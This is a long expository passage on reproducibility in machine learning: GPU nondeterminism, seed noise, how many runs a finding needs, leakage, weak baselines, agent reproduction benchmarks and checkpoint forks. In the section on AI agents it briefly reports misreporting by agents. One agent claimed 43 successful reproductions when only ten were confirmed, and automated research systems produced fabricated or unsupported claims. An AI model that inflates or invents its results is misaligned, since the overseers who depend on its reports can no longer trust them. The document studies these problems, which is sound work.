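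The fix does not cover a change in the number of GPUs. To add *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one GPU may calculate ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, while two GPUs, each holding two of the numbers, calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, tested twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs on problems from a mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B gave an average of twelve different answers per problem, and still almost eight with the batch fix. It gave only one when the software always added in the second pattern, whether on one GPU or several, but responses took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary software.

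These differences can change the scores that researchers report. Changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the competition problems by more than 4%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a variation of up to 9% from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. That paper finds the problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers can move the score this much. Even so, a research agent that evaluates the old model on two GPUs and the new one on four may mistake an effect of the hardware for an effect of its own change.

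In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own answers, rounding can alter the experiment. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and rounding differences lead the two to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs calculated bit-for-bit identical probabilities. It also went smoothly with a statistical correction for the mismatch, so an exact match was enough to prevent the collapse here but was not required.

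### The price of exactness

Training can now be made deterministic on a single type of machine with fairly little slowdown. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch's general deterministic mode slows training by 20% to 30%. Replacing only the operation that made its own network nondeterministic slowed training by about 1%, and independent runs on the same hardware then produced identical weights. Yang and colleagues built a fixed order of addition into a compiler for GPU programs. Of the 27 programs they tested, 19 ran within 10% of their usual speed, including five that ran faster.

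Developers of large models have begun to accept this trade-off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes software that is deterministic from training through use, "with minimal performance overhead". This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that model size is no longer an obstacle to exact reruns.

Getting the same bits on different types of machine slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues, of the company Gensyn, trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any single training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. All these machines have to round numbers the same way, so the fastest chips can't use their usual methods. On 48 GPUs, the reproducible software processed about 217,000 pieces of text per second, compared with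 1.14 million for an optimized PyTorch version.

The actual run was slower still, at about 169,000 pieces of text per second, because after each step it also calculated a fingerprint of the model's complete state for later checks. At that speed, training on 400 billion pieces takes 27 days, compared with about four for the PyTorch version. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $94,000 instead of $14,000. To limit the slowdown, the team had trained the model with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and by the end its loss differed from the PyTorch version's by about 0.2, much more than the 0.03 difference the researcher with the story model was looking for.

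### A repeatable run is still one draw

Exact reruns let engineers trace what happened in a run. If the loss jumps at step 40,000, an engineer can return to the last checkpoint, add more logging and watch the jump happen again. A programmer who tidies up the code without meaning to change the results can compare the weights from runs before and after the change, and a single different bit reveals a mistake. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends deterministic training for debugging hardware and software.

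Traceability is even more useful when an agent does the work. If the agent reports a loss of 1.52 and a person repeats the run and gets 1.54, the gap might come from hidden nondeterminism, an error, or a false report. With deterministic software on the same machine, the two numbers should be identical, so any gap needs an explanation.

However, an exact rerun provides no new evidence about whether the extra component helps. With a fixed seed and deterministic software, the story model's loss will be 1.52 with the component and 1.55 without it every time, so a hundred repetitions contain no more information than the first pair of runs. An agent that counts agreement between reruns as confirmation will become more and more confident in a difference that may be due to luck.

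Giving both versions the same seed doesn't remove chance from the comparison. The extra component changes the arithmetic from the first step, by much more than one bit, and Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit was enough to produce almost the full spread of results. The researcher still has only one of the possible results with the component and one of those without it. To measure how much the results vary, she has to change the seed deliberately and train again, as many times as the size of the effect requires. Determinism on one type of machine adds little enough overhead that she can combine it with such repeats. But with the resources needed for one run as exact as OPEN-1B's, she could train six ordinary models with different seeds.

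## Seed noise and the number of runs a finding needs

The small story model's held-out loss varies with the seed, so each training run is one draw from a distribution of losses. Seed noise is the spread of this distribution, which researchers usually express as the standard deviation, *s*. If the distribution is bell-shaped, about two thirds of the runs land within one *s* of the mean.

In the example from the first section, the extra component seemed to lower the loss by 0.03 with the first seed, but the average gain over both seeds was only 0.005. Since the runs differ from one another by roughly 0.02, a gain this small could easily be chance.

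### What varies with the seed

Besides the starting weights and the order of the data, the seed may determine the random changes made to training examples, which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step, and the split of the data into training and test sets. Tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the size of the training steps, also adds variation, because a second search with other random choices will probably end at different values.

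Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources separately on five tasks, which ranged from classifying images to predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. They trained 200 times for each source, varying only that source. The choice of data caused the most variation, which they measured by repeatedly drawing a new training set from the available examples and testing on the rest. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. Tuning, which they repeated 20 times with each search method, caused about as much as the starting weights. As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the sources are not independent, so their shares don't add up to the total.

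The data matter so much largely because test sets are small. If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *m* separate questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For a model that gets half of 500 questions right, this is 2.2 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula matched the observed variation reasonably well on their three classification tasks. A larger test set would therefore remove much of the largest component of the variation, whereas running more seeds on the same test set would only measure more precisely how the method does on those 500 questions.

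The same problem affects any repeats that have something in common. If every two of *k* runs have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*s*²/*k* + (*k* − 1)*ρs*²/*k*.

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches *ρs*². With *ρ* = 0.5, a thousand runs are hardly better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar when they varied only the starting weights, which was the usual practice. Even on the task where this method worked best, many such runs were only about as good as two fully independent ones.

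Fully independent repeats each need a new tuning search, and a hundred of them took 1,070 hours. Reusing the settings from one search reduced this to 21 hours. When everything else varied, the runs with reused settings were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task.

### Seeds and biological samples

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, compares the random factors in deep learning to measurement noise in a physical experiment, and criticises the field for not repeating its experiments often enough. Variation between biological samples is probably a closer comparison. A physicist who weighs an object ten times measures the same object each time, whereas training with ten seeds produces ten different models, just as ten mice are ten different animals.

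A single trained model can also score differently from one test to the next, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) showed for game-playing agents. Part of the total spread comes from training and part from testing, and repeating a test usually takes much less compute than repeating the training. Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 0.8 points and a single test contributes 0.9, for a total of 1.2. Testing each model nine times and averaging the scores reduces the total to about 0.85, which roughly halves the number of models the researcher has to train.

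The same statistics apply to models and mice, but models are much easier to obtain. Training a model with a new seed takes only computing time, while a researcher who needs more mice has to breed them and wait for them to grow. With deterministic software, she can also recreate any individual model exactly.

Variation between patients, however, is part of what researchers study in a medical trial, because doctors want to know whether a drug will work for other people. The corresponding question in machine learning is whether a method works on other data and tasks, and running more seeds doesn't answer it.

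### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose the researcher trains each version *n* times, and the true difference between the versions is *d*. The average for each version has variance *s*²/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2*s*²/*n* and standard deviation *s*√(2/*n*), which is called the standard error.

She wants to limit two errors. To keep false alarms at 5% when the versions are equally good, she accepts a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so *d* has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

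*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*s*²/*d*² ≈ 15.7*s*²/*d*².

With a spread of 1.2 points, she needs about 6 runs of each version to detect a difference of 2 points, 23 for 1 point, and 91 for half a point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. For the story model, with a spread of about 0.02, she needs 7 runs of each version if the component really lowers the loss by 0.03, and 251 if it really lowers it by only 0.005.

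The formula assumes that runs are independent, that the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for both versions, and that *s* is known. A researcher who estimates *s* from a handful of runs should add at least one or two runs to the number the formula gives.

With fewer runs, the comparison is often useless. If the spread is 1.2 points and the true difference is 1 point, one run of each version puts the worse version ahead 28% of the time. Three runs of each detect the difference only about 17% of the time. When they do, the measured gain is at least 1.9 points, the minimum needed to pass the threshold, which is nearly twice the true gain.

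This greatly reduces the number of ideas a research agent can test. Karpathy's program runs about a hundred five-minute experiments in a night. If each idea needs 23 runs, and 23 runs of the unchanged program serve as a shared baseline, a night is enough to test three ideas. An agent can try many ideas once and repeat only the promising ones, but it then has to account for having chosen them based on noisy scores.

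### Pairing runs by seed

Instead of comparing two separate groups, the researcher can run both versions with seed 1, both with seed 2 and so on, and average the differences within pairs. If the paired results have correlation *ρ*, the variance of one difference is 2*s*²(1 − *ρ*), and the number of pairs she needs is the earlier *n* multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. For a spread of 1.2 points:

| True difference (points) | Pairs needed, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
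|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 46 | 19 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The best design gives both versions the same data split within a pair and draws a new split for the next pair. Sharing a split correlates the two versions' results, which helps because subtracting one from the other cancels the luck they share. Reusing the split across pairs would correlate repeats of the same version, and their shared luck would stay in the average.

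Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero. This can easily happen when the versions share only a seed, because even a one-bit change can make two runs diverge. Sometimes the versions don't even start from the same weights. An added layer uses up some random numbers, so the layers after it get different starting weights.

A recent study contains an example of each outcome. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether language models learn better from ordinary text after a short first phase of training on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets. They trained a 3-billion-weight model three times with this phase and three times without it, using matching seeds. Without the phase, the average score on ten benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The phase raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7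 points.

These gains have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, compared with about 0.31 expected from unpaired runs with the same scores. Pairing appears to have removed most of the noise, possibly because both versions in a pair read the text in the same order. On another test, which measures how well the model predicts a text containing a repeated list of nouns, the differences had a slightly higher standard deviation than expected from unpaired runs, 0.044 compared with 0.034. Three pairs are too few to establish how pairing affects the noise on either test. Even if the paired scores had no true correlation, three pairs would show a correlation as strong as the one in the benchmark averages roughly one time in seven.

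### What too few runs have led to

A well-known warning about small numbers of seeds comes from deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like the results of different methods, and a statistical test comparing the groups gave *p* = 0.0016.

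That *p*-value is hard to take literally, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will show a large difference by chance. The experiment shows that a false difference of this size can occur, but it doesn't measure how often. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported the effect for two algorithms, using random groups of five. It also mentioned that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

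Groups of five were normal or even large at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number and instead suggested power analysis, the type of calculation used above to find *n*. *How Many Random Seeds?* then carried out this analysis for comparisons of two algorithms.

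Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often common ways of comparing methods go wrong. They simulated researchers who accept a new method if it beats the old one by about two standard deviations, the average published improvement on the tasks studied. With one run of each method, these researchers accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of the improvements the team considered worthwhile, meaning that the new method would win at least three quarters of individual comparisons.

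Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same threshold raised the share of missed improvements to about 90%. A method that wins three quarters of comparisons is about one standard deviation better, and averaging makes the measured difference more likely to be close to that value, which is below the threshold of two. Repeats help only if the researcher lowers the threshold as the noise shrinks. The team's preferred test, based on how often one method beats the other, missed about 30% of improvements and had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

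More recent work on coding agents has the same problem. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained open models to fix software and scored them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects. They compared 78 conditions with three seeds each. The median standard deviation was 1.2 points, while improvements in this field are typically 1 to 3 points.

The true noise may be somewhat larger, since three runs tend to understate the spread. If every condition had the same bell-shaped noise, a median of 1.2 would imply a true value of about 1.44, and detecting a one-point difference would take 33 runs per version instead of 23. Shen and colleagues describe the total as 234 evaluation runs, so some or all of the noise may come from the same trained models attempting the problems again rather than from training.

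The result of one of their ablations depended on the seed. Many of the example solutions used for training were too long for the model, so the team cut them off and tested how much of each solution had to remain. With two of the three seeds, keeping about 95% of the steps worked best. With the third, 92% was best and the 95% setting scored 2.2 points lower. An agent that ran only the third seed would have picked 92% and seen no sign of a problem.

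Shen and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, and more when the expected improvement is below three points. In their table, they suggest about 15 for a one-point effect, but the formula printed with it gives six. Six is too few because the formula accounts for noise in only one of the two methods and doesn't ensure a high chance of detecting the effect.

Small samples also make it too easy to conclude that something has no effect. The team found no significant difference between four levels of strictness in checking the training examples (*p* = 0.066) and concluded that strict checking was unnecessary at the scales they tested. But with three runs per level, they could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. A research agent that deletes every component without a significant effect to simplify a program could lose many small gains this way.

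Large effects don't need many runs. When Shen and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the training examples, the score fell from 41% to 23%. They report only one run without the reasoning, but the 18-point drop is about 15 times the typical noise.

### One run of a large model

Repeat runs become harder to afford as models grow. One standard run of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-weight model took about 1,136 GPU-hours, which is about $3,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. Their main comparison covered 12 combinations of model size and training text. They could repeat only the one their conclusions most depended on, so all the other results come from single runs.

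To compensate, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model at six points in the second half of training and called a gain stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation across these checkpoints. Averaging removes some of the noise, but not chance effects that last the whole run. On the noun-list test, the first seed showed an improvement of 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.024 across checkpoints, which counts as stable. With the second seed, the result was 0.014 worse than without the artificial sequences.

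Larger models would need fewer repeats if noise shrank with model size. There is some reason to expect this for the loss, which averages over a huge number of predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's small language model, the variation in perplexity corresponds to only about 0.0025 in the loss. Scores on downstream evaluations are usually based on far fewer answers, many of them marked only right or wrong, so they can vary more. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' repeats, the average over ten benchmarks was steady, but the gain on the science question set OpenBookQA was 1.9 points with the first seed, 0.2 with the second and zero with the third.

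Whether downstream noise shrinks with scale is still unknown. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute their consistent benchmark results partly to large training batches, but they repeated runs at only one model size. Shen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 points for their two models with 8 billion weights, and 0.7 and 1.9 points for their two with 32 billion. These figures don't suggest that noise shrinks, but each comes from only three seeds, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

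By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with ten times as many weights costs a hundred times as much to train. The number of runs needed is proportional to *s*², so detecting the same difference in the larger model costs the same only if the noise falls to a tenth. It might fall that far, or already be small enough for one run to suffice, but a researcher can't find out without repeating some large runs. Three runs each of two versions at 10²⁵ operations would cost about $100 million at the earlier estimate of $17 million per run, and would give only a rough estimate of the noise.

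Shen and colleagues recommend checking whether a large run fits the trend of smaller ones, which takes less compute. They treat a result far from the trend as more likely to be noise or overfitting than a breakthrough. In their own experiments, a smooth curve relating score to training cost had an average error of 0.4 points. An error that small is partly expected, since the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven data points. If a single large run lands above the curve, the researcher still has to repeat it to learn whether the method works better at that scale or the seed was lucky.

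## Why published machine learning results often fail to reproduce

A lucky seed can mislead even the team that ran the experiment. Other researchers usually have only a short paper and whatever files its authors released. They often can't reproduce the published result, even though experiments are programs that they should be able to download and run.

Sometimes other researchers can't repeat an experiment because the code or data is private, the software no longer runs, or the paper omits details that affect the result. In other cases, an exact rerun gives the published number but doesn't reveal that the paper's conclusion is wrong. The original researchers may have tuned the older method less carefully than their own, let test data leak into training, or mistaken random variation between seeds for an improvement.

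### Working from the paper alone

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported on 255 papers that he had tried to implement between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and he made most of the attempts for a software library he maintained. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For large effects, he accepted a rough match, so a measured 300-fold speedup would confirm a claimed 700-fold one. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

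Clear writing was the strongest predictor of success. Raff reproduced all 45 papers that he needed to read only once before implementing them. This link is partly circular, since trouble with an implementation also sends the reader back to the paper. Papers that stated their settings, had more tables, or had fewer equations per page were also easier to reproduce. He suspects that tables help because they give an exact number to aim for. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

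Help from the authors seems to have mattered a lot. Raff emailed the authors in 50 cases. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. He acknowledges that a reply may also have made him try harder. Still, the authors often knew something their papers left out. He recalls ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients the reader had to derive, and missing settings that looked minor but changed the results. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

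Raff found no relationship between a paper's year and his success, so if there is a crisis, it has lasted for decades. Releasing code made no significant difference either. Because he never looked at the code, this only suggests that authors who release code don't write more complete papers. One person with particular interests made all the attempts, and a different programmer might have failed on different papers.

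### Baselines with too little tuning

A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one with. Suppose the researcher with the small story model tries twenty step sizes for the version with the extra component, but trains the baseline, the version without it, only at the usual step size. The gain of 0.03 may then come entirely from the better step size. Running more seeds won't reveal the mistake, because the version with the component really does reach a lower loss, even if the component isn't the reason.

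Unequal tuning can mislead a whole line of research. In the 2010s, researchers kept publishing new language model architectures with apparently record results. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used a large automatic search to tune the settings of several of these architectures and of the LSTM, an older standard design. The well-tuned LSTM beat the newer models and set new records on two common test sets.

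*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had reported dramatic rises in accuracy over the years, but they often changed the network, the optimizer or the treatment of the training images along with the method. Under equal conditions, the newest methods were only marginally better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better. Musgrave et al. point out that a paper's theory of why a gain occurred must be wrong if the gain doesn't exist.

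Broader tests of the transformer have given similar results. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared more than 40 proposed modifications in one codebase, and many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 newer modifications, using several random seeds to measure the noise. Two passed a strict statistical test in a model with 1.2 billion weights, but one of those two failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

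These tests gave every modification the same training recipe, which can be unfair to a new method that needs different settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns against both this and weak baselines, and recommends a comparable tuning budget for each method. It lists nine items to tune for a strong baseline with AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. Trying three values of each in every combination would take 3⁹ = 19,683 runs, or about $4,900 at 25 cents for a five-minute run. Smarter searches need far fewer runs, but the expense helps explain why researchers do less tuning on the baseline they hope to beat.

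Some reported gains remain when the new method and the baseline are tuned equally well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven optimizers and found that the best alternatives to AdamW still trained models faster, though only by a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a modification of the Muon optimizer and attributed most of its benefit to unequal tuning, but also found a small real advantage that grows with model size.

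### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the target it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship doesn't exist outside the dataset, so the model usually performs better in testing than in use.

One of their examples is a model that predicted whether patients had high blood pressure. Its inputs included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure, which makes the task trivial and the model useless for new patients. In another study, images from the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients. Suppose a fifth of the test patients also appear in the training data, and the model gets all of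 them right because it recognises them. If it is right about 70% of the others, its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. That is six points above its accuracy on new patients, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where four studies in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two sets. Two others had incorrectly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the fourth had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic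 regression. The errors could be found only by examining the code and data, not by reading the papers.

In 2023 the two researchers counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include only errors that somebody looked for and reported, so they are not failure rates. The share of papers with problems also varies widely between the reviews on the list. One review found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers.

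Most of these papers come from sciences that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine and genetics. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this work from research on machine learning methods, so their counts don't measure how often methods research goes wrong. Researchers who develop methods often use public benchmarks with a fixed split into training and test data, which prevents some kinds of leakage. The fixed split doesn't stop them from choosing settings based on test scores, and Musgrave et al. found that researchers in metric learning had done this.

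### What AI agents can reproduce

AI agents can now attempt reproductions. The benchmark *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It sorted the papers into three tiers according to what their authors had released. Each agent attempted each paper once, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall.

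| Tier | Released by the authors | What the agent has to do | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the model | 34 | 41% | 23% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 27% | 22% |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the program from the paper | 33 | 12% | 10% |

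For each paper, the team chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and set the number an agent had to obtain. One paper, for example, reports that its method classifies 79.42% of a set of satellite images correctly. The agent receives the paper, links to the released files and this target, but has to work out the right configuration itself. Unless the paper states its own tolerance, a result within 5% of the target counts as a match, so here the agent needs an accuracy between 75.4% and 83.4%. About a third of the targets are looser, such as a baseline the result has to beat.

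A run needs more than a matching number to count as a reproduction. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs and output files, traces every reported number to the command that produced it, and scores the run from 0 to 10. Only runs that score at least 8 count, and an agent that copies the number from the paper gets zero. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores, and the model agreed with them fairly well on which runs had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

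DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% to 12% is probably real, but the difference between its results on the top two tiers could easily be chance. Another agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better on papers without code, at 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. They also didn't ask people to attempt the same reproductions, so nobody knows how many of the 100 results an expert could have obtained.

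### Failures with everything released

In the Run tier, the agents had code, data and weights but still failed in 105 of 136 attempts. They rarely ran out of computing time. Across all tiers, unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29% of their budget.

In 18 of the Run-tier attempts, the agent's main error was measuring the wrong thing, such as a different checkpoint or dataset than the paper used. This mistake is easy to make because projects usually continue after publication. The current code for one paper loads a newer model than the one originally tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded only because it went back to an older release. For seven papers in the benchmark, the released files contain a setting that contradicts the paper.

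Other agents could not get the software to work, although the papers were only about a year old. MiniMax-M2.7 failed eight Run-tier attempts, mainly because of installation problems, and five of those attempts involved packages with no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors. On one paper in the Reimplement tier, two incompatible library versions silently corrupted the training data, and the agent noticed only after training a model on it.

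Released code can also differ from the method in the paper. One training script accepted a setting of 0.9 but ignored it, so the model trained with the default of 0.5. In another project, the code meant to switch on the new method compared a lower-case name with an upper-case one, so the method was never switched on. Agents found and fixed both errors, then reproduced the target numbers.

The second of these reproductions matched the paper's perplexity but made the conclusion that the new method helps much less certain. The paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it, a gain of 0.97. After the repair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash measured 24.93 and 25.07, a gain of 0.14. The grader accepted the run because 24.93 is close enough to 25.76, and noted the smaller gain as a deviation from a single seed. But a tolerance of 5% allows any perplexity up to 27.05, so a model without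 the new method would also have matched the target.

In another 24 Run-tier attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but missed the target. Seed noise, hidden nondeterminism, an undetected error by the agent or a mistake in the paper could explain each miss, and there is no way to tell which without human reproductions.

Agents that had to write code themselves often failed because they didn't check it. One paper reported an accuracy of 61.4% for a simple baseline and 65.9% for its new method. MiniMax-M2.7's version of the baseline reached only 54.2%, a clear sign of an error, but the agent built the new method on it anyway and got 40.8%. Across the benchmark, this type of mistake was the main cause of failure in 63 of 400 attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 also claimed 43 successful reproductions, while the grader confirmed only ten of its runs.

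### Checklists and code policies

For several years, conferences have tried to make papers easier to reproduce. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS introduced in 2019: a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors submit with their work. In May 2026, NeurIPS announced that reproducibility would become an official track of the conference.

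Most NeurIPS papers now come with code. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI system to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and people checked only some of the classifications. Of these papers, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% were in the tier without code. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates held for the whole conference, it would reproduce about 30% of the papers in these three tiers. This estimate is rough because the benchmark excludes the most expensive experiments.

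It is hard to say how much of this openness is due to the policies, since authors also have other reasons to share code. Written documentation is still often incomplete. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 experiments and had to estimate the rest. Requiring authors to release their code lets other people discover errors such as poorly tuned baselines and leakage, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the civil war studies, but it doesn't prevent those errors.

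Agents could do some of the work of checking whether published results reproduce. An attempt in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average, so a conference could afford to test every accepted paper with experiments of similar size. At current success rates, however, a failed attempt would more likely reflect the agent's limitations than a problem with the paper.

### Missing records and missing knowledge

If poor record-keeping causes most of these failures, automation could prevent most of them. A research agent can easily log everything it does, including unsuccessful runs. Another agent would then not have to guess which checkpoint produced a number or ask for missing details. It could also see whether the first agent had tried twenty step sizes for one version of a method and only one for the other. A biologist can't keep as complete a record, because many properties of a cell culture are difficult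 or impossible to measure.

A less hopeful explanation is that researchers need knowledge that they don't think to write down, and that agents lack it too. An experienced researcher who gets 54% from a baseline that should reach 61% stops and looks for the error. She also knows which of a project's many details are likely to matter. Nobody can get this judgement from the logs of somebody else's experiment, and the agents' failures with complete releases seem to support this explanation.

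*RECLAIM* can't settle the matter, because even in the Run tier the agents worked with files that people had selected and tidied, not with full logs. Some of the missing judgement does seem to improve with stronger agents, since the two stronger ones built on unchecked code in 20 of 200 attempts, compared with 43 for the two weaker ones. But the stronger agents measured the wrong checkpoint or dataset no less often, in 21 attempts compared with 17. Better records would probably help most with that error, because a log could identify the exact file behind each published number.

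Complete logs would help less with under-tuned baselines and leakage. An agent told to beat a baseline has the same reason as a person to put its effort into the new method. The log would show the imbalance, but someone would still have to look for it and rerun the comparison fairly. So far, automated research has not been more trustworthy by default. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of 45 manuscripts by six automated research systems. An automated review accepted ten, and 59% of the subsequent human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

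## Checkpoint forks and ablations as controlled experiments

When researchers tune a new method more carefully than its baseline, the two programs differ in both method and tuning, so nobody can tell which difference caused the gain. According to premise 3, this is easy to avoid in machine learning because a researcher can change one thing and keep everything else the same.

In a perfectly controlled experiment, the researcher would observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. If a patient's blood pressure would be *y*₁ after taking a drug and *y*₀ without it, the drug's effect on that patient is *y*₁ − *y*₀, but a doctor can measure only one of the two numbers. Medical trials therefore compare the averages of two randomly chosen groups. Suppose the drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by exactly 5 points, and blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation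 of 15 points. The formula from the section on seed noise then gives a little over 140 patients per group, whereas one patient would be enough if doctors could observe both outcomes.

Biologists can get closer to the ideal by using inbred mice, or by giving the same patient a drug one month and a placebo the next. But inbred mice still grow up differently, and in the second month the patient is older and may still feel the drug's effects. Microbiologists can freeze part of a bacterial population and restart from it later, although each frozen sample contains different cells.

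### Forking a training run

A checkpoint fork comes closer than any of these. Suppose the researcher trains the small story model for 20,000 steps, saves it, and starts two branches from the saved files, so that both branches are the same model up to the fork. One branch then continues unchanged, and the other with a single change, such as a lower learning rate.

The weights alone are not enough to resume training properly. A complete checkpoint contains:

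- the weights;
- the optimizer state, which for common optimizers such as AdamW includes two running averages per weight, calculated from past steps;
- the position in the data, so that the branches continue with text the model has not yet read;
- the state of the random number generator, which decides, for example, which parts of the network dropout will switch off next;
- the step count, because most programs change the step size according to a schedule.

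The story model has ten million weights, so the weights and running averages come to 30 million numbers, or about 120 megabytes at 32 bits each.

If the optimizer state is missing, the first steps after the restart will be unusual and the loss may jump. This disturbs both branches equally, so the researcher can still compare them with each other, but she can't safely compare either one with the original run, which never stopped. The control should therefore be a second branch, even if the original run has already finished, unless she has checked that an unchanged restart reproduces that run exactly.

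Forks also save computing time. If *k* branches share the first fraction *f* of training, together they take as much computing time as *f* + *k*(1 − *f*) full runs. Ten branches that split off after 90% of training take as much as 1.9 full runs instead of ten.

Forks work well for testing changes to the data, the optimizer or the settings, but less well for changes to the model itself, because a new component has no trained weights in the checkpoint. The researcher can add a component that outputs zero at first, so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at the fork. But this only tests adding the component late, and it might have been more useful if it had been there from the start of training.

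With deterministic software, two unchanged branches end with identical weights, so any difference between a changed and an unchanged branch is an effect of the change. A medical trial can't establish such an effect for an individual patient. However, the change may have had its effect only by disturbing the run. Smaller steps, for example, may be better or worse for learning from stories, but they also slightly alter every later weight, and Summers and Dinneen found that altering a single bit could change a run's result.

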